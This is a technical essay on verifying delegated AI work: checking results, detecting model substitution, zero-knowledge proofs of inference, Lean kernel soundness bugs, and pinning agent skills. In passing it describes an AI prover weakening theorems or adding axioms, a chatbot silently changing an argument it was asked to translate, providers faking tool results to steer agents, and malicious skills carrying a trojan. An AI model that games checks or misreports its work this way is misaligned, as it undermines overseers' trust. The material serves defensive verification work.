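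But the checkers can be wrong. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) describes using formal methods to examine LEDA's checkers, which revealed a logical error in one case. A certificate may also depend on a condition that the checker doesn't test. To show that a number is missing from a sorted list, a program can point to two neighbouring entries with the number in between. The check takes two comparisons, but it proves nothing if the list isn't sorted, and confirming the order means reading the whole list.

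### Checking programs that return only an answer

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) deals with programs that return no certificate. Its *result checker* checks the program's output on a given input by making random choices, and it may also run the program on other inputs. With high probability, the checker accepts if the program is correct on every input and rejects if the program is wrong on the given input. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject.

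One of their checkers tests a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. Suppose the program answers that they differ. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program gets this right every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program can only guess. If the checker repeats the test 20 times, the chance of guessing right every time is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

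In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published an even simpler check for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. Suppose the rented server returns a matrix C as the product of A and B, and each matrix has n = 10,000 rows and columns. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes n³ = 10¹² multiplications. Freivalds's test compares A(Br) with Cr, where r is a column of random zeros and ones. Computing Br, A(Br) and Cr takes n² = 10⁸ multiplications for each, or 3 × 10⁸ in total.

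For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns C, which has 51 instead of 50 as its last entry. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the test misses it. Of the four possible choices of r, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

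Each test catches a wrong C at least half the time. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in position j. If the rest of r stays fixed, changing its j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes that row's product with r, so at most one of the two values can give zero. Twenty tests take 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, under 1% of the work of recomputing, and miss an error with a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰. Drawing the entries of r from a larger range makes a miss less likely. In arithmetic with d different values, one test misses an error with a probability of at most 1/d, according to the University of Washington's *CSE525* lecture notes.

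This bound comes from the checker's own coin tosses, so it holds even if an attacker knows the test and chose the error to evade it. But the server must return C before the checker draws r, and the checker must run somewhere else, because whoever controls the server could otherwise read r first. Six billion multiplications take an ordinary laptop a few seconds. GPUs usually compute with limited precision, so the comparison needs a tolerance for rounding, and errors smaller than that tolerance will pass.

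### Proofs that someone ran a whole computation

Few operations have a check as good as Freivalds's. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) present a method for a much larger class of computations. A *prover* does the work and then answers a *verifier's* random questions about it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's time grows in proportion to the length of the input plus the number of steps that must happen in sequence. This saves a lot of time when most of the work can happen in parallel, as it can in a neural network. The prover has to do more work than the original computation, but still a feasible amount.

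The main ingredient is an older procedure called *sumcheck*. Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The verifier confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where 2 + 7x is 37. The prover must now justify 37, and sends g(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The verifier confirms that 11 + 26 = 37.
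3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where 11 + 15y is 71, and computes g(5, 4) for itself. This is also 71, so it accepts.

A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a wrong line in step 1, and that line would meet the correct one in at most one point. Unless the verifier happens to pick that point, the prover is left with another false claim about a smaller sum, which the verifier catches in the last step. The method is unnecessary for four cases, but a sum over a billion cases takes only about 30 rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues use sumcheck to check a computation layer by layer, from the output back to the input, reducing a claim about each layer to a claim about the one before it.

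Their guarantee holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. But the prover and verifier have to exchange messages, and a delegator may prefer a short written proof that anyone can check later. Such *succinct proofs* need cryptographic assumptions. In a scheme by Joe Kilian, the prover writes out a very long proof in a redundant format that makes any error show up in many places. It then computes a short hash of the whole text and sends it as a commitment. The verifier asks to see a few random places in the text. The prover can't adapt the text to these questions unless it can find two texts with the same hash, so the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

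Silvio Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange questions and answers by having the prover compute the questions from a hash of what it has already written. The security analysis treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no actual function is. Goldwasser and colleagues called it highly questionable whether any real function could substitute for a random one. Proof systems for language models use the same technique today.

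### Which model wrote this?

The successor in the invented handover has the hash of the third-party model's weights, but the hash doesn't show that the rented server used those weights for a particular answer. Whoever runs the server could substitute a cheaper model to save money, and an attacker could write the answers directly. This hardly matters for proof drafts, which go through the proof checker anyway, but it matters for code and the search index.

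Researchers call it *model substitution* when a provider fraudulently serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The replacement might be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant or an unrelated model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). It might also be the advertised model after *quantisation*, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that a provider can switch models for only a fraction of requests, which no single response reveals.

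Services that offer the same model do differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Moonshot AI compared vendors of its open-weight model Kimi K2, some reached only 61 to 72% similarity to the reference version in their use of tools. This doesn't establish fraud, since bugs can also change a model's output. The paper describes one in Anthropic's own service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. A successor that relies on the output has a problem whether the cause is fraud or a bug.

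An auditor without the weights can examine only the model's text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared services that openly declared different precisions for the same model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a test on eight samples scored 1.00 at telling 16-bit from 8-bit versions of a large Qwen model, but only 0.67 at telling 8-bit from 4-bit versions of a DeepSeek model. Honest providers also choose different settings, so an audit needs to allow for a range of legitimate services. *API-TAIL* does this with 200 requests, for under $0.16 in charges and a few minutes on a GPU. However, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on output often fail under realistic substitution strategies.

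#### Recomputing a sample

The successor has the weights, so it can run the model on another machine and compare the outputs. They will often differ even if everyone is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result, and a busy server changes that order depending on how many requests it is handling. In one experiment, a Qwen model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most likely token.

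Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking one token at a time. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and common software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. If both machines generate the noise from the same starting number, or *seed*, the choice is almost fixed. In their method, Token-DiFR, the checking machine reads the provider's text and works out which token it would have picked at each position. More than 98% match exactly. For the rest, the gap between the two tokens' scores measures the disagreement, and the average gap over many tokens shows whether rounding can explain it.

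In tests on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, this check detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the standard score could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting when the honest machines used different GPUs. The provider does no extra work, and the checking machine can process all the tokens at once, typically three to five times as fast as generating them.

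*Activation fingerprints* need far fewer tokens. Along with the text, the provider sends a compressed sample of the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally on the way to its output. *TOPLOC* (2025) keeps some of the largest values from the last layer, which takes less than a thousandth of the storage needed for all the activations. In experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found TOPLOC's single fixed threshold inadequate for detecting smaller changes such as quantisation. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data.

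Fingerprints show that the right model has read the text, but a cheaper model or an attacker could have written it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheat would still have to run the whole text through the right model. By their own figures, though, reading is several times faster than writing, so cheating could still save money, and an attacker who wants to insert a particular sentence won't mind the expense. Token-DiFR's shared seed leaves much less room for forgery, although a forger can still choose between tokens whose scores are nearly tied.

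*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in real use. The project trained a language model partly on computers its developers did not control, and its validators could check work up to 100 times faster than those computers produced it. To save more computation, they could check only a random sample, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. How well sampling works depends on how often the provider cheats. If a provider cheats on 10% of answers, 44 random checks have more than a 99% chance of catching at least one bad answer. If an attacker changes only one answer in 10,000, the same number of checks has less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. The successor should therefore sample routine output but recheck every answer that goes into a release.

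#### Proving every step

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else, so a company can use one to show that it ran its secret model without publishing the weights. The company first commits to the weights, then proves that the committed model produces the given output from the given prompt. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the proof uses sumcheck for the matrix products and tables of permitted values for functions that are awkward to write as sums.

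The cost of proving has fallen quickly. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. The GPUs in this table differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable:

| System | Model | Tokens per second, one GPU | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
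| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | Solberg |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | Solberg |

The systems also prove different things. Sable's proof covers every token of the reply, including random choices and the decision to stop. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. The start-up Attestable limits the text to 16,000 tokens for now, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The time per token also depends on length. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2, a small, old model, took 104 seconds on a CPU, but proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as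 proving 4.

Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof is about 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one CPU core. In Solberg's analysis, a false proof passes with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³. The proof isn't zero-knowledge, which is no drawback for a model with published weights. Because a proof needs an exact function, the system replaces the model's rounded arithmetic with whole numbers, which reduces accuracy. The whole-number version has the same top choice of token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

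A proof is rarely the best value for the successor. By Solberg's ratio, rerunning those 4,096 tokens on a second machine would cost around 0.15 cents. The successor would have to trust that machine, whereas a proof requires trust only in a short checking program and some cryptographic assumptions. Proofs make most sense when the verifier cannot run the model, when the weights are secret, or when somebody else may want to check the answer a year later.

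Schemes that need less computation prove only a sample of the steps. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the server commits to all the activations, then reveals those along a random path from the output back to the input. A path works better than scattered single values because two different models often disagree only in the later layers. Proving takes milliseconds. The test reliably detected models that behave very differently, and several attempts to forge activations failed, but there is no proof that every forgery would fail.

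*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses a sampling method that lets the provider keep its normal software. The default settings tolerate bad computation in every response, up to just under half of the total compute. They catch a provider that sends requests to a cheaper model but miss one that swaps 49% of the tokens. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

If two separate companies run the same model and at least one is honest, the successor doesn't need a proof. When their answers differ, it asks both for their results at the halfway point, moves to the half where they first disagree, and repeats. In a calculation of a billion steps, about 30 rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step that the successor can compute itself. Anchuri and colleagues describe such a protocol. Both companies must do the calculation in exactly the same way, or rounding differences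 will look like a dispute.

These methods establish which computation produced the text, but not whether the text is true or whether the correct model has hidden behaviour. In an agent, they also don't check what happens between the model's calls. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can steer the agent just as well by leaving the model alone and fabricating what a tool returned.

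### When checking is not enough

The successor can check a tool's results instead of trusting the tool only if it can state what a correct answer is, test an answer with much less work than producing one would take, and finish the test before acting on the answer.

Often nobody can say exactly what a correct answer is, for example when the task is to find the most relevant documents or write readable code. A wrong definition is worse than none, because the check then gives false confidence. If the customer's constraints leave out the drivers' rest breaks, an illegal timetable can come with a valid certificate that it is the cheapest.

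In other cases the definition is clear but there is no quick test. In 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of no certificate for the lowest-weight set of links whose removal splits a network in two, although good algorithms find such a set. They also proved that every deterministic program can return certificates, provided someone has already proved the program correct. The certificate is the program together with its proof, and the checker verifies the proof and runs the program again. This saves no computation, and all the difficulty lies in proving the program correct. An empty search result has no quick test either, since the successor could confirm it only by going through all 40,000 documents itself.

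Some answers can't be checked until it is too late. Suppose the plugin's tool server reports that a version of a package is safe, and the successor builds a release with it. If the report was false, the evidence may not appear until months later, after customers have installed the release.

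## Require a proof with the code, and test the proof checker

Checking a program's answers one at a time doesn't help when a single bad run could do the damage. In the invented handover, for example, the plugin's script could delete the repository the first time it runs. The certificate can instead cover the program itself. The supplier proves that the program behaves acceptably on every input, and the recipient checks the proof once, before running anything.

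### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced this method as *proof-carrying code*. Their example was a packet filter, a small function that an application gives to the operating system to pick out the network packets it wants. For speed, the filter runs inside the core of the operating system, where a malicious one could overwrite anything in memory. The host accepts a filter in four steps:

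1. The host publishes a *safety policy*. It might allow a filter to read only the packet and to write only to a small scratch area.
2. A program called a verification-condition generator goes through the filter's machine code and produces a logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
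4. The host generates the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula. If it does, the filter can run without further checks.

Suppose every packet has at least 64 bytes, numbered from 0, and a filter has to find the port a packet is addressed to. The port number comes after a header whose length h can be from 0 to 60 bytes. A field in the packet gives h, and the filter reads bytes 16 + h and 17 + h. For a packet of n bytes, the verification condition is that 17 + h < n for every possible h and n. This is false, because with h = 60 and n = 64 the filter would read byte 77 of a 64-byte packet. Ordinary packets have h = 20, so tests on them would not reveal the problem. If the supplier adds an instruction that discards the packet unless 17 + h < n, the condition becomes "if 17 + h < n, then 17 + h < n", which is trivial to prove.

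The host doesn't need to know who wrote the filter or check a signature. An attacker who alters the code also alters the formula, so the old proof no longer fits unless the altered code is also safe.

Necula and Lee wrote several filters in hand-tuned assembly language. Each proof needed checking only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters made safe by other methods. Necula and Lee's simple theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, and sometimes a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. According to Yee's lecture notes, *CSE 227*, proofs in the original prototype could grow exponentially with the length of the program, which was a concern for larger programs. In 1997, Necula extended the method to assembly-language additions to programs in ML, a high-level language, and proved that the encoding of policies and proofs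 was adequate.

The proof guarantees only that the code follows the policy. A filter can obey every rule about memory and still select the wrong packets. The guarantee also depends on the verification-condition generator, which in one early commercial system was a C program of about 23,000 lines. If the generator overlooked one kind of memory access, an unsafe program could still have a valid proof.

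In 2001, Andrew Appel proposed *foundational* proof-carrying code to take the generator out of the trusted base. The host defines in logic what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory, and defines a safe program as one that can never reach a forbidden state. The supplier has to prove safety from these definitions and the ordinary axioms of logic. The supplier may still use a generator, but must then prove that the generator's method is sound. Appel and colleagues later built a checker of under 3,000 lines, including its axioms and definitions. The proofs were much harder to produce, however, and the description of the processor remained in the trusted base.

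Linux requires no proof from suppliers of its small extensions, called eBPF programs. Instead, a verifier inside the operating system analyses each program. This means less work for suppliers, but the host relies on a more complicated verifier. Jia, Qin and colleagues found that this verifier rejects some safe programs (*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax*, 2025).

The method was rare for decades because writing proofs took so much labour, much of which AI has now removed. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated production cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, a language for formal proofs with its own proof checker, and then used AI provers to find the proofs. Klaus and colleagues argue that AI output cannot compromise soundness because Lean checks every proof.

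That argument depends on two conditions. First, the prover must not choose what it proves. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) warns that an agent with access to the proof files may weaken the theorem, leave a gap in the proof or add a convenient axiom. The paper's system has a separate agent write each statement before the prover sees it, freezes the statement, and allows only listed axioms. Second, Lean must accept only valid proofs, but for part of 2026 it also accepted some invalid ones.

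### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A Lean proof passes through two programs. The *elaborator* expands what the author wrote into full logical detail, and the *kernel* checks the result. Only the kernel has to be in the trusted base, because it should reject whatever the elaborator gets wrong. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, according to *Lean4Lean*, a paper about verifying a Lean kernel.

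On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture predicts that any starting number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written kernel, accepted the disproof. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains how it passed.

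Lean lets users define a new type of data by listing the ways to build it. A definition is *nested* if the new type occurs inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel generates a helper type. If the existing type had a parameter that none of its components used, the helper type omitted it, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. A user could supply a malformed expression there and make the kernel accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

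The elaborator would have caught the malformed expression, but the disproof bypassed it and sent the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, turned down suggestions to block that route. An attacker could also write the stored proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

Nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the type name in expressions that extract one component of a structure, and the malformed expression was one of these. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

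On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one, a common-cause failure that arose because its author had copied the official design for this feature.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the size of Lean's kernel. In Isabelle, the proof assistant Paulson works on, users derive features like nested types from a few axioms outside the kernel, so mistakes in them cannot produce contradictions. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed. De Moura replies in effect that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs and a current version of nanoda would have rejected it. Needing two bugs makes an accidental false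 proof unlikely, but it gives much less protection against an attacker whose AI can search both programs for weaknesses.

### The bug hunt

Lean's developers and outside researchers then looked for more. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI that specialises in cybersecurity to find a first batch of programming mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda caught all of them, so Paulson's observation soon needed an update. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three further routes to a proof of False that Selsam's models found in August.

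One involved the kernel's cache of earlier comparisons. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test can miss a true equality. It may therefore find that A equals B and B equals C but fail to find that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results in a structure that joined such chains together, so its result for A and C depended on which comparisons it had already made. A crafted input could exploit this inconsistency to produce a contradiction.

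In the second case, the kernel had to check whether an expression was a proposition. When the check was inconclusive, the kernel returned "no" instead of rejecting the input, which skipped a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.

The third fault was in the runtime, the software that supports every compiled Lean program. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an input could push that count past its maximum, corrupt the object and eventually produce a proof of False.

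In September, the security company Trail of Bits announced a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough for a margin. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, traces it to a mismatch between compiled code and a logical definition, not to a kernel soundness bug. Lean can run a calculation as compiled code and take the result as an axiom, which is faster than having the kernel work through it. The mismatch was in a function that cuts pieces out of text. For a piece at an enormous position, the definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code gave the entire text. Together, these results "proved" that an empty string was not empty. Anyone who had Lean list the axioms behind the theorem would have seen an extra one for the compiled calculation.

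| Fault | Where it was | Would nanoda have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested types (Collatz) | Official kernel | Yes, but Kumar's old copy had its own bug |
| Remembered comparisons | Official kernel | Yes |
| Undecided propositions | Official kernel and nanoda | No |
| Reference counter | Lean's runtime | Yes, since it does not use that runtime |
| Text function (Fermat) | Compiled code | Not needed, since the axiom list shows the problem |

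The undecided-propositions bug is the most worrying for a delegator that plans to rely on two kernels. Unlike lean4lean's copied bug, it affected a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Separate implementations are less likely to share errors, but their errors aren't statistically independent, because both have to implement the same complicated rules.

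All three August exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so an honest author would have been very unlikely to trigger them. That is less reassuring for the third-party model's drafts, which are unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts such proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

The bugs so far were programming mistakes, not errors in Lean's logic, and a proof about the kernel can rule out such mistakes. In October, de Moura (2026) reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean 4.35.0 comes with four kernels besides the official one. A single command rechecks a project with all of them and with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

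One of the new kernels, con-leche, has a machine-checked consistency proof. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, so one can interpret all the accepted definitions and theorems as true statements about sets. False has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. Löb's theorem does not rule out this consistency proof, because the proof assumes that the set theory is consistent.

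Con-leche is also fast. It checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

A proof about con-leche's source code does not rule out errors that a compiler or runtime introduces. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into a Rust version called con-ron, and proved with the verification tool Aeneas that it follows the same algorithm. The two versions run on different compilers and runtimes, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Diverse double-compiling applies a similar idea to compilers. The evidence that the algorithm is right comes from the consistency proof, and agreement between con-leche and con-ron adds none because they share that algorithm.

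A successor that runs all these kernels still has to assume several things:

- The set theory is consistent. Mario Carneiro's model, which con-leche's proof follows, needs the usual axioms plus *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction here, but no proof from weaker assumptions can exclude one.
- The official kernel was right about con-leche's proof. A kernel with a history of bugs checked it. Other kernels can repeat the check, and a public test suite, the Lean Kernel Arena, includes con-leche among its test files. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* shows that kiota, yet another independent kernel, accepts it.
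- The compilers, runtimes and arithmetic libraries work. Lean now refuses to build with older versions of GMP, a library for large whole numbers, because bugs in them could lead to unsound results.
- The hardware behaves as the software expects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, recalls that formal proofs did not protect anyone from Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, because the processors did things that the proofs' models of them left out.

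Size limits what external kernels can check in practice. De Moura writes that the current way of running them does not scale to the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines. Kiota gives no verdict on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. A library for timetables and delivery routes should be far smaller.

### Is this the theorem you wanted?

None of these kernels can check whether a theorem is the one its author intended. A valid proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to read that statement to judge whether it matches the intention.

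The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example. It states Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A theorem statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because it is easier to prove than the right statement, whereas a false statement can't be proved at all. Suppose the optimisation library defines a delivery's slack as the deadline minus the arrival time, and the theorem is that slack is never negative. If times are natural numbers, Lean defines 5 − 8 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A van that arrives at hour 8 for a deadline at hour 5 then has a slack of 0, and the theorem holds for every timetable, however late the vans are. All the kernels would correctly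 accept the proof.

Formal statements often differ from what people intended them to mean. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena Project reports that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Mismatches are also common in automatic translation. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, whose check of meaning rejected 60.7% of the formal statements that compiled.

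In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) audited a collaborative project on fast multiplication. Its website marked five of ten goals as proved. Three of the five theorems covered the full goal, and the other two covered only particular numerical cases. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that if the kernel accepts a finished proof, an auditor needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, because an odd or useless intermediate lemma does no harm.

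Even that can be a lot of reading. Xena Project describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. It had not met anyone who had checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the theorem could be proved, since a mistake in one of them would probably have made the classification false. This does not apply to specifications like the one about slack, where the mistake makes the theorem easier to prove.

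AI judges can help with the reading but are not yet good enough to do it alone. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's positive verdicts were wrong because the formal statement was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the statements that did match. A judge like GPT-6 Sol is better for a release because, although it sends many good statements back for review, it doesn't approve bad ones.

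A written proof can also differ from the formal one that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, with a faulty argument that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. The only test of success was whether the proof compiled, so it could not detect that the chatbot had repaired the argument instead of translating it.

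Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, whereas the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and derivation in Lean. These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem, which Lean has checked, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written argument is wrong. But a successor that builds on the paper's four-derivative estimate is relying on something that the Lean code does not prove.

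Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. No program can therefore translate all such prose faithfully, but anyone can still settle what a particular theorem about delivery routes should mean.

The same gap appears in verified software. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes searched for bugs in lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents built with proofs of correctness. The search found no errors in the proved code, but it found two problems outside it. An input could crash the program because nobody had specified how it should handle that case, and Lean's runtime had a memory error.

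### What the successor should receive

Suppose the proof checker in the invented handover is Lean. The delegator should first hand over the theorem statements, in files that neither the successor nor the third-party model can change. A Lean tool called comparator takes a trusted file with the statements and an untrusted file with the proofs, builds the untrusted file in a sandbox, and then checks outside the sandbox that the proofs are valid and the statements match. The list of permitted axioms in its settings should contain only Lean's three standard ones. The sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, leave nanoda switched off, so the delegator has to turn it on.

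Each statement should come with tests and a sentence in ordinary language saying what it is meant to guarantee. For the theorem about slack, one test would be a timetable with a late delivery, which the specification must reject. Another would be a timetable that everyone agrees is good, which it must accept, because a specification that nothing can satisfy is useless too. Ideally, someone other than the author of the proofs writes these tests. The successor will need to add theorems over six months, and it should have to submit each new statement for review separately from its proof.

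The AI also hands over the finished proofs, the library of earlier proofs, and the exact version and hash of every kernel. The successor should check the proofs with several kernels, including con-leche or con-ron, and run at least one of them somewhere other than the rented GPU server, to avoid a single fault affecting every check. If the kernels disagree, the successor should treat the theorem as unproved until somebody finds the reason.

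The successor can't simply keep its tool versions fixed, because a copy of nanoda that was one week out of date accepted the Collatz disproof. But updates can change results. *The Footprint Moved* describes what happened when the website Artificial Wasteland applied Xena Project's tests to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean, and eight theorems now listed an axiom that the site's pages had left out. Thirteen descriptions on the site also overstated what the files proved. After each update, the successor should rebuild everything and compare the axiom lists. It should also test each kernel on known false proofs, including the Collatz one, and reject any kernel that accepts one of them.

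A proof checker does little for the plugin, because its supplier sends no proof and nobody has a precise policy that its prose instructions and remote answers could satisfy. The optimisation library has a further gap, because a theorem about the routing algorithm covers its mathematical description, while customers run compiled code. Unless the project also proves that the code implements the description, as Klaus and colleagues' pipeline does for Rust source, the delegator should record this as an assumption, and the successor should not describe the released code as proved.

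## Show where software came from and that the reviewed version is what runs

Nobody will send a proof with the plugin, so the delegator has to rely on someone having read it. A review is useful only if the version that the reviewer read is also the version that runs on the successor's machine, perhaps months later. The usual way to connect the two has five steps:

1. Review the source code and everything else in the package that affects what it does, including prose instructions.
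2. Pin the reviewed version by its hash, so that every later request is for those exact contents and not for the latest release.
3. If the supplier distributes a compiled program, obtain a signed record of how the supplier built it and from which source.
4. Compare that record with a policy that names the acceptable repository, builder and signer.
5. Compute the hash of the files that arrived and compare it with the pin before any of them runs.

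Only the first step checks whether the software is good. The other four show that the copy that runs is the one that was reviewed, so they won't catch a mistake in the review.

Many marketplaces for agent skills leave review to automatic scanners, which disagree badly. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers then examined 2,887 flagged cases from several sources alongside the skills' software projects, and only 15 still looked suspicious. Some of the other cases could still be malicious, because an attacker can write a project whose code and documentation fit together. But a delegator that rejected every skill flagged by any scanner would lose nearly a third of the catalogue, probably for very little gain in safety.

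Even a careful review quickly goes out of date if nobody checks that the reviewed version is the one running. Red Hat points out that someone who reinstalls an unpinned plugin gets whatever is on its main branch at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

### What signatures and build records prove

A signature covers only the bytes that were signed, and a package usually contains many files. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes attackers who exploited this. Since July, they have published fake versions of popular skills that include a genuine, validly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++. When the updater starts, it loads a helper library from its own folder, where the attackers have put a malicious one. The updater still passes a signature check because nobody altered it. The files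 were still in 487 public repositories on November 26. Skills.sh listed one of the malicious skills with three security audits, all marked as passed.

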